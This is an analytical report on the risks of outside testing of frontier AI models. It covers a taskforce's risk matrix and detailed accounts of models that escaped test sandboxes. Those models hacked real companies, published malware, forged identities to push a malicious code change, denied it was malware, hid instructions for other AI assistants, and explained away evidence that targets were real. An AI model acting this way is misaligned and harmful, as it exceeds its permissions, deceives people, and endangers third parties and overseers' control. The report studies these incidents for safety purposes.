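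The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025. Thirty-nine experts took part in the workshops or were consulted individually, including testers, cybersecurity specialists, policy experts and staff of AI developers. Google supported the project and has an interest in the outcome because outsiders test its models. However, the recommendations do not obviously favour Google, since they make developers responsible for all the technical controls.

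The report covers only closed models, whose weights the public cannot download, and only testing by companies and independent researchers. It therefore leaves out UK AISI and CAISI, although developers have given both institutes models with reduced safeguards.

### Seven risks and one outcome

The taskforce identified seven categories of risk. The examples here are hypothetical.

| Risk | What happens | Example |
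|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy of the model, by taking its weights or training another model on its answers | A tester copies the weights from a research server and sells them |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one | A tester passes notes on the training methods to a competitor |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself | A tester with fine-tuning access adds a hidden trigger that turns off refusals |
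| Safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards without altering the model | A tester finds a jailbreak and gives it to a criminal |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material gets out by mistake | A tester leaves transcripts in a public folder |
| Credential compromise | An attacker gets hold of a tester's login | A tester types a password into a fake sign-in page |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after the agreed period, and someone exploits it | An intruder finds a login that still works months after the test |

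Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as an outcome of these risks, though it can also follow from legitimate access. They cite a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to automate break-ins that may have affected at least 17 organisations.

Most of the taskforce's real examples did not involve model testing. For manipulation, it cites WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals built on a model that anyone could download, so its maker needed no special access. The LLaMA leak is the only example in which a developer had given outsiders a model for research. The taskforce classes it as accidental exposure, although somebody deliberately posted the weights online.

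These cases show that the attacks are possible, but give little evidence of how often testers are responsible. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents.

### Distillation by a tester

A tester without access to a model's weights could still help a rival copy the model through distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they can also distill a competitor's.

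In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), security research programmes were among the routes most often exploited to set up such accounts, and the company tightened verification for these programmes. A developer therefore has good reason to check that anyone requesting a researcher's account is a researcher.

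In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broader accusation that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies' methods included getting models to write out their reasoning, which is valuable training material.

A limit on the number of requests would stop a tester from distilling a model on the largest scale. MiniMax's campaign involved over 13 million exchanges. To match it in 20 business days, the Code's example of a sufficient testing period, a tester would have to send over 650,000 requests a day. But Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, or about 7,500 a day over the same period. An honest tester would send that many requests to run a 750-question benchmark ten times.

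Testing and distillation also look alike. Anthropic says the signs of distillation are a very large number of repetitive requests aimed at a few abilities, and many capability evaluations fit that description. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Doing this to a tester by mistake would spoil the test, and the tester might not notice. Developers should exempt approved testers from altered answers and agree with them beforehand on the expected number and type of requests.

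Many developers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, partly to prevent distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that this protects less than developers have assumed. Giving a tester the raw reasoning may therefore add less risk than it seems to.

### How the matrix rates each type of access

The taskforce's main product is a matrix that rates how much different types of access contribute to the seven risks and to weaponisation. High means the access is a primary means of carrying out the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. Medium means the access meaningfully helps, and Low means it contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent. The ratings for three types of access are below.

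| Risk or outcome | Sending queries | Reading internals | Writing to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
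| Access persistence | Medium | Not applicable | High |

**Sending queries** covers everything a tester can do by prompting the model and examining its output, including any raw reasoning and log-probabilities. It is rated High only for safety bypass, because a jailbreak is a kind of query. But any customer can try to jailbreak a public model. The ratings do not account for what the likely adversary can already do, so a High rating does not necessarily mean that a tester's access adds much danger.

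The matrix has no separate row for helpful-only models. These models have no trained refusals to bypass, so a Medium rating for weaponisation seems too low for them, at least if they are more capable than the models a criminal could download.

**Reading internals** covers both activations and weights, which present very different risks. The High rating for theft makes sense for weights, since anyone who can read them all may be able to copy them. It is too high for a tester who sees only selected activations through an interface that limits how much data can leave. Hurel and colleagues' example of accidental exposure is badly configured cloud storage that reveals a file of weights, which does not apply if the tester never has such a file.

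The distinction will matter more if testers need to look inside models more often. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that participants at a May event thought testers might need to, partly because models can recognise tests. A developer that looked only at the combined rating might refuse to share activations because of a danger that comes mainly from sharing weights.

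**Writing to internals** means changing a model's weights, activations or safety controls, and includes fine-tuning. Hurel and colleagues consider it the riskiest type of access, and it has four High ratings, more than any other type. Someone with write access could plant a backdoor or train away the model's refusals, and an intruder who retained that access could keep making changes.

The extent of the damage depends on which copy of the model the tester can change. A backdoor in the copy that the developer later releases could affect every user. If the tester works on a separate copy that the developer deletes afterwards, the backdoor is deleted too. The tester could still use the altered copy for a crime before then, so isolation does more to prevent lasting manipulation than to prevent weaponisation.

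### What the ratings can support

The ratings are expert judgements informed by published research and reported incidents, not measured rates of misuse. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and open to change, but do not report how the experts settled each rating or where they disagreed. Hurel and colleagues want developers and testers to collect data on actual incidents and use it to correct the matrix.

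Stolen credentials and accounts left open add to the risk of every type of access, even where the matrix marks one of them "not applicable". Each row has a rating for credential compromise, access persistence or both. The matrix marks persistence as not applicable to reading internals, but a tester whose account stayed open could keep copying weights after the contract ended. It also marks credential compromise as not applicable to tools and outside connections, but that type of access includes login tokens, and an earlier table in the report lists stolen credentials among its risks.

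The number of access types also varies within the report. There are six in the summary, seven in the main text and two tables, and eight rows in the matrix because it separates training data from evaluation data. The taskforce took the matrix's levels, AL1 to AL3, from Charnock and colleagues, but it puts raw reasoning in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put it in AL1. The two sides of a contract that promised "AL1 access" could therefore interpret it differently, so the contract should list exactly what the tester will receive.

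### The controls and who is responsible

The taskforce divides its controls into technical, procedural and contractual measures. Technical measures restrict what a tester or intruder can do. To prevent theft, for example, a developer could keep the weights in a secure enclave or use a system that blocks exports. To prevent reconstruction, it could offer an interface with only the functions a particular test needs. Fine-tuning would take place in a sandbox, and testers would sign in with multi-factor authentication and hardware security keys.

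Procedural measures cover how people work. Developers and testers would review logs of each session, store transcripts securely, train staff in security and agree on what to do if a test reveals something unexpected. They would also coordinate disclosure of vulnerabilities, so that a jailbreak does not become public before the developer can fix it.

Contracts would require both sides to report breaches and would require testers to destroy sensitive data after the work. Testers would also have to report dangerous dual-use capabilities within a set number of hours. The taskforce also suggests safe harbours for good-faith research, which would give testers some legal protection.

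Hurel and colleagues assign every technical measure to developers and every contractual measure to developers and testers jointly. Procedural measures are also joint, except those against capability reconstruction, which are the developer's job. No measure is assigned to testers alone. Joint responsibility suits incident reports, because either side may notice a problem first, but it suits storing transcripts less well, because a developer cannot protect files on a tester's computers. For tasks like storage, the contract should make one party responsible and let the other check the work.

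The taskforce lists personnel screening among its measures against theft, and vetting of testers among those against weaponisation. It does not say what a screener should look for or what should disqualify an applicant. OpenAI and other developers have published little about their own background checks, and the taskforce's recommendations do little to fill that gap.

**Checks on the tester's own security** are more clearly defined. The taskforce wants a mandatory assessment before access begins, whereas the contract extracts that OpenAI has published set no technical standard for testers' computers. Figures from other industries support such an assessment. Third parties were involved in 48% of the incidents in Verizon's annual study of data breaches, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*. Attackers got in through software vulnerabilities in 31% of cases and by abusing credentials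 in 13%. The study was not about AI testers, but it suggests that a developer should check whether testers keep their software up to date and sign in securely.

**Expiring credentials** would shut off access automatically at the end of the agreed period. Offboarding, the procedure for ending someone's access, has to cover cases that an expiry date misses, such as a researcher who leaves the testing firm halfway through a project. The taskforce recommends termination checklists and a search for dormant accounts. These measures place very little burden on honest testers.

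Some of the other measures could hinder testing. The taskforce proposes a strict ban on "distillation-style" data logging, but testers need to keep many of a model's answers to support their findings. A contract could let them keep transcripts for a fixed time in agreed storage and forbid training models on them. The taskforce also lists "IP non-compete clauses" without defining them. If such a clause barred testers from working for rival developers, it would be hard to justify in a field with so few qualified organisations.

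The table of controls has no entry for model manipulation, even though the taskforce rates write access High for that threat. Sandboxed fine-tuning, which the taskforce lists as a measure against safety bypass, would help. A developer should also give the tester a separate copy of the model and verify that no altered weights enter the release version.

Charnock and colleagues note that developers may lack staff with experience of such safeguards, or that those staff may have no time. They suggest that testers and developers follow common standards, so that they spend less time negotiating terms, and that developers appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation.

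No such standard for access existed when the taskforce's report came out or a month later, according to RUSI's commentary *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The commentary also asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are excluded. The taskforce's controls do not provide for an appeal.

### Why the number of testers matters

The arithmetic that applied to leaks of LLaMA's weights also applies to testers' credentials. Suppose each tester has a 1% chance of losing their credentials during a year, and that the losses are independent. Among *n* testers, the chance of at least one loss is:

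1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

With 5 testers this is about 5%, and with 30 it is about 26%. The 1% is an illustration, since nobody has published the real rate for AI testers.

Shorter access reduces the risk. If the risk is constant through the year and each of the 30 testers has access for only one month, the chance of at least one loss falls from 26% to about 2.5%. Developers can therefore keep a large and varied group of testers without leaving all their accounts open.

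The calculation also assumes that every tester is equally secure. If 29 testers each had a 0.5% chance of losing their credentials and one had a 15% chance, the overall risk would again be about 26%. Without the weakest tester, it would be about 14%. A security assessment that caught that tester would reduce the risk almost as much as halving the number of testers.

Assuming independence overlooks the risk from a shared supplier. In August 2025 attackers stole tokens from Drift, an AI chat service that companies had connected to their customer databases. A token lets one program into another without a fresh sign-in, so the attackers could use them to take data from Drift's customers. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, CyberScoop reported. The attackers had also stolen tokens for other services connected to Drift, and Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread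 Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised.

Suppose 30 testers all kept their credentials with one supplier, and the only danger was a 1% chance of a break-in there. The chance of losing at least one credential would be 1%, far below the 26% for independent testers, but a break-in would expose all 30. The average number of lost credentials would be 0.3 in both cases. A developer that looked only at the chance of at least one loss would prefer the shared supplier, even though a single break-in could force the developer to cut off every tester in the middle of their work.

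The harm also depends on what each credential gives access to. Developers should therefore reserve the most powerful access, such as write access or use of a helpful-only model, for the few testers whose work requires it, even if they let many others test the ordinary product.

### The model's own misbehaviour

Hurel and colleagues concentrate on attacks and mistakes by people. They mention that a model may itself behave in ways its developer did not intend, for example by covertly pursuing its own goals, but they set this danger aside. As a result, their discussion of tools and outside connections covers how an attacker might use a connection to feed the model hidden instructions or keep access to the system, but not how the model might use one to attack someone else.

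Two months after the report came out, OpenAI models undergoing safety tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a person directing the attack, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Background checks and expiring passwords don't stop a model from doing this while an authorised tester is using it. A sandbox could, but only if it restricts the model's outgoing connections as strictly as outsiders' access.

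## Irregular's misconfigured cyber tests

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 happened during a test that OpenAI ran without outside testers. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure the hacking skill of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, with reduced refusals and without its production classifiers. The models had no direct internet access, but according to OpenAI (2026), they found an unknown vulnerability in the software that supplied them with code packages, used it to get online, and took the benchmark's solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests, where it found break-ins that had started in the test environment of an outside firm, Irregular.

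### The firm and its tests

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a security-testing company in Tel Aviv. It raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to ComplexDiscovery. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) reports that Google also uses it.

Irregular builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can get in attacking them on its own. Before a release, it typically runs thousands of simulations or more on several models and delivers results in about 48 to 72 hours, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The tests that went wrong were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the contestant must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data called the flag.

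As in other capability evaluations, the developers had switched off safeguards, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic's models ran without the classifiers and monitoring the company normally uses to prevent misuse. The models still had their safety training, so they were not helpful-only models, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

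Leaving the classifiers on would have prevented the break-ins, but only by ending the tests almost as soon as they began. When Anthropic later ran them over the transcripts, the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, which Anthropic grouped into three incidents, a model broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could get online. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

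Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional company with the same name as a real one. After failing to find the flag in the simulation, the model attacked the real company's website, extracted credentials and reached a database of several hundred rows. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account.

Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic now thinks all 15 belonged to security vendors that were scanning new software for threats. One of the systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into the vendor's database. In the last run, an internal research model's practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into a company's application.

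This count was incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed, including one of a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of these more closely, and Anthropic found no further case of similar severity. The total rose to four incidents in seven runs.

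In the January case, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command to do so failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness, not Irregular's environment. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also searched for other machines and took over one that belonged to a third party.

### How the models reacted to signs that their targets were real

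In July, Anthropic compared the three models by reading their reasoning. For its 9 September assessment, it also reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence available to them.

| Model | Reaction during the test | Result of the later experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Wrote that the target was real and continued | Stopped when an instruction said access was prohibited |
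| Mythos 5 | Considered that the target might be real, then argued that it was simulated | Went ahead about as often when given more evidence that the internet was real |
| Internal research model | Treated its targets as simulated for most of the run, then recognised a real company and stopped | Stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point |

Opus 4.7 seems to have misjudged whether it had permission more than whether the company was real. When Anthropic interrupted the run with questions, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When asked who had authorised it, it always admitted that it had no authorisation for a real company's production system. In reruns, it acted against the website in some way about 69% of the time, often just by reading pages. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and a direct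 instruction cut it to zero.

Mythos 5 is the most worrying case. Early on, it reasoned that publishing its software on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", but then decided that the internet was simulated. It then looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account, which is an unlikely step in a practice exercise. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the test, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in only 1% of its steps.

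Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. When given stronger evidence that the network was real, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, roughly the same rate as without the extra evidence. When told plainly that the host was on the public internet, it did not use that route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

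The internal research model was the newest of the three and the only one to stop on its own. In July Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned against drawing conclusions from three incidents. The 5.5% figure suggests that the model stopped partly by luck. But when Anthropic added an option to end a broken task without penalty, the model always took it within four turns of finding its target gone.

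Later tests also show no steady improvement from one model to the next. In an exercise that could not be solved within its rules, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%, but the older Opus 4.7 did so in 22%. These tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour, and their targets were simulated, while the original targets were real. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often such harm would happen elsewhere.

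### The cases at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident on 29 July, and OpenAI disclosed it on 4 August. The fictional target's name again matched a real domain. OpenAI's model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials for it. OpenAI blamed a misconfigured environment and said the models had been told they had no internet access.

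Meta's case became public that week. The company said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying the model had guessed credentials for websites "it thought were part of the test". Irregular then confirmed that all four developers had disclosed the same issue.

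Accounts differ on why the models could get online. Anthropic attributed it to a misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither side knew about. Irregular says the access was unintentional. But a source told Axios that the sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). If the source is right, the main fault was that Irregular and its customers lacked a shared description of the test.

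### Detection and notification

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's system |
| April | The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic reported in July |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and stops all its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and tries to reach the three organisations |
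| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| By 6 August | Meta confirms its case |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| 18 September | News of Google's case appears |

Anthropic at first reached only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It has since notified all the affected parties. Irregular had not noticed the problem either and learned of it from its customer.

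The public heard about the cases slowly. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told the affected developers by late July. Yet on 7 August the firm declined to say whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had the same problem, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). A tester may owe its clients confidentiality, but here that confidentiality left outsiders with the impression that three developers were involved when there were four.

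### Irregular's explanation

In its August statement, Irregular attributed the shared company name to "human oversight". It normally checks that a fictional name does not belong to a real business, but its initial review missed the little-known domain. Irregular said there were no active issues and that it had added safeguards. A source cited by Semafor said the company had also cut off internet access for the models it tests until it had a new containment process.

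The firm said the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's first count, six in 141,006 runs, is about 1 in 23,500, though some of those runs may not have been Irregular's. If each run had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a break-in, a firm that ran 5,000 simulations before a release would still have about a 39% chance of at least one.

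Irregular also wrote that the problem came from "a single evaluation scenario". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three July incidents had a different fictional scenario and the January incident involved another challenge. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He also criticised the statement for omitting dates, the names of those responsible for the fixes and criteria outsiders could use to check the improvements. The Record noted that the statement also omitted the total number of incidents.

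The statement's summary said Irregular had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not confirm its case until a month later. Further down, the statement mentioned only "some of the relevant parties".

### Operational failure or misalignment

On 30 July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", mainly because the models had been told they were offline and had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, which was arguably reasonable.

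By 31 August, Anthropic was describing an operational failure together with two alignment issues. These were motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep its existing belief, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also criticised its own operations more harshly. It admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that its security work that spring had missed third-party evaluations "above all".

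In the September assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said it believed. Anthropic still thinks proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

That last point is the best argument for an operational failure, since no model could have attacked a real company from a sealed network. Models from four developers, with different training, broke into real systems from the same firm's environment, which also supports this explanation. Constantin concludes that the problem was mainly one of managing a supplier, and that a model attacking things inside what it takes to be an exercise is doing what the exercise required.

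This description fits a model that has seen no sign of the outside world, but Mythos 5 saw plenty of evidence and explained it away. Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 and other Claude models from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of reruns, Opus 4.8 in about 80%, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 in all of them. The instructions and the open connection were the same, so the difference must come from the models. The comparison is limited because each model inherited Mythos 5's earlier actions and took only one turn. In reruns of the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back.

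Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts in Mythos 5's activations. It found hints that the model was less certain internally than in its statements, but calls these results inconclusive. What the model did when the evidence changed is stronger support for the case for misalignment. Anthropic did all of this research on its own models, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

The operational failure explains how the models reached real companies, and misalignment helps explain why some of them continued once there. With the classifiers off, a developer depends on the sandbox and the model's own restraint, and in these tests neither was reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

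### What vetting could have caught

Ordinary vetting would probably have approved Irregular. Its identity was not in doubt, it had relevant expertise and well-known clients, and nobody has accused it of misusing a model. Checking how it stored passwords or protected access to the models would have helped guard against theft and intrusion, which played no part in these incidents.

Inspecting the test environment had a much better chance of catching the problem. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called keeping models offline a matter of "basic control measures", according to Semafor. An inspector could have tried to open a public website from inside the exercise, but would have had to try it from every machine because the models reached the internet in different ways. Opus 4.7 had a direct connection, Mythos 5 used credentials it found during the task, and the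 internal research model went through its practice targets. Checking only the machine where the model started could have missed the last two routes.

The fault also went unfixed for months, since the early version of Opus 4.6 got out of the test environment in January by the same path that the internal research model used later. A thorough inspection in between could have exposed the path in time to close it, although Irregular would still have needed to repeat the inspection whenever it changed the environment.

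Vetting could also have covered the fictional names. A routine domain lookup should have revealed any name already in use, even if its owner was obscure. Irregular could have registered any unregistered name itself to stop someone else from doing so later.

Developers could have asked who was monitoring the tests and what would lead that person to stop one. Irregular says existing monitoring tools flag most of the attacks that models are supposed to make, which makes real problems hard to spot. Justin Elze, the chief technology officer of TrustedSec, told The Record that this seemed like a problem to solve before offering testing services. His criticism is reasonable, but it also applies to Anthropic, which generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six bad ones.

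Anthropic's monitoring might also have missed the worst case even with access to the full transcript. One of its monitors for reckless behaviour flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. A developer vetting a tester's monitoring should therefore ask whether it checks network traffic as well as what the model writes.

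Some of the faults were outside Irregular's control. Anthropic's prompts did not specify which systems were off limits, and its harness stopped the early Opus 4.6 from giving up. The short turnaround for results also left little time for checks. A written description of each test, agreed by both companies, might have revealed these problems, which an inspection of Irregular alone would not have found. The description would have needed to specify whether the machines were online, which targets the model could attack and how it could stop.

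## The UK AI Security Institute's test with safeguards off

On 25 July 2026, a day after Anthropic identified the break-ins from Irregular's test environment, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) started its own hacking test. In ten runs, models took action against real people and organisations. UK AISI had deliberately given its models internet access, whereas the models at Irregular were online by mistake.

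### A trusted government tester

UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models. AISI says developers keep working with it because its evaluations are rigorous and reproducible, and argues that state testers are uniquely able to contribute national security expertise. Major laboratories supply their models under voluntary agreements, according to Country News' *OpenAI Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*.

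As a "trusted testing partner", the institute can switch off developers' cyber classifiers for its capability evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

UK AISI limits its staff's access by role and has also looked for weaknesses in its own systems. In April 2026 it reported that an AI agent in a sandbox on its research platform had identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. On 7 July AISI described using advanced models to search the platform for misconfigurations. Two weeks later it reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations.

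The institute therefore knew before the July test that models would look for routes their testers had not intended.

### The runs and the results

The test compared an existing cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with a new one. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. The prompt told them to act as cybersecurity experts, break into three connected environments and retrieve a flag. It listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were out of scope, according to OpenAI, but did not explain what they were allowed to do on the internet.

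UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Share affected | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

Mythos 5 had nine of the ten affected runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol had one. If the ten had fallen at random among the two models' 78 runs, Mythos 5 would have had nine or more of them only about 1.7% of the time. That figure is not reliable, because it assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not. A Mythos 5 agent left public messages on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. In GPT-5.6 Sol's affected run, the agent reused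 a GitHub access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public.

The test was also not designed to compare how well the models stayed within limits. Some runs had a faulty prompt, and models may have been more likely to exceed limits on one range than on the other. A controlled comparison would use the same mix of ranges and prompts for every model and isolate the runs from one another.

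UK AISI later came closer to this in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through the same 100 scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or less. These results support the ranking of Mythos 5 above GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the exact shares from July.

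### The attack on an open-source project

The most serious sequence began when Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to the exercise and found a project that it seems to have wrongly connected with its task. It proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code. If the project's maintainer had accepted the change, the code could have spread to the project's users, which is known as a supply-chain attack.

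The model created false identities to press for approval and sent messages to the project's two maintainers. It also hid instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might read and follow them. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the model denied it and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. In its reasoning, it planned to delay the second account's supporting comment so that the accounts would not look coordinated, according to extracts from the institute's technical report quoted by software developer Willison (2026).

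A human maintainer recognised the change as malicious and refused it. The member of the public had opened the code in an isolated environment, so the model briefly gained access to that environment but not to the person's ordinary computer. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. In its own analysis, Anthropic described the model's behaviour as severe (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*).

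GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were much less elaborate. Besides reusing the token, it registered accounts with outside services and made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet. That set-up did not work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

UK AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The institute stopped every run within an hour. Later that day it disabled access to the models for all users and briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

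### The causes the institute names

Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. UK AISI's basic explanation is that the models were trying to solve the exercise and kept looking for new routes after the obvious ones failed.

**Hard and misconfigured tasks** made this worse. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise appear unsolvable within its intended scope. Correct prompts would probably have removed some of the pressure to break the rules, but models also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

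**Open internet access** gave the models a way to reach outsiders. The institute had accepted this risk with earlier models and admits it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

The activity continued because the general security monitoring was not built for the test and caught the unusual traffic only after the fact. It might have missed a model that used only its ordinary connection to GitHub. A monitor that followed each run in real time could have raised an alarm when the model opened its first false account.

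**Unstated limits** are the easiest of these faults to fix, but the later experiments show that testers can't rely on instructions alone. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary that Mythos 5 worked from during the long task, indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. With all 16, the model still continued the attack in every sample. Adding a further section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. The researchers note that testers would more often put such a rule in the main prompt, where it might work better.

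Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as part of the exercise. It often inferred that he was an AI agent because his project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers use Claude. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. Yet when they asked the model directly, it often acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person.

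### Which privileges a realistic hacking test needs

The institute wanted to learn what a capable human attacker could do with these models. Such an attacker can download tools, look up known vulnerabilities and write to a company's employees. That is a good reason to give a model more than an empty machine, but it does not mean the model needs to contact real strangers.

| Privilege the models had | Whether the test needed it | A narrower version |
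|---|---|---|
| No cyber classifiers | Yes, because they could block the attacks under test | Switch them off only for the agreed runs |
| Downloads from the internet | Partly, because the models needed tools | Approved downloads or a local copy |
| Accounts, messages and uploads on any website | No | Simulated websites and people |
| Access to material left by other runs | No | Separate storage and no shared public accounts |
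| Long runs without a dedicated monitor | Long runs may be necessary, but unwatched ones are not | Live monitoring that can stop a run |

Of the models' privileges, only the disabled classifiers and the ability to download files served the test's stated purpose. The models held the others because UK AISI had opened the whole connection instead of only the parts the test required. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol did not need either of its unsanctioned actions to complete the exercise.

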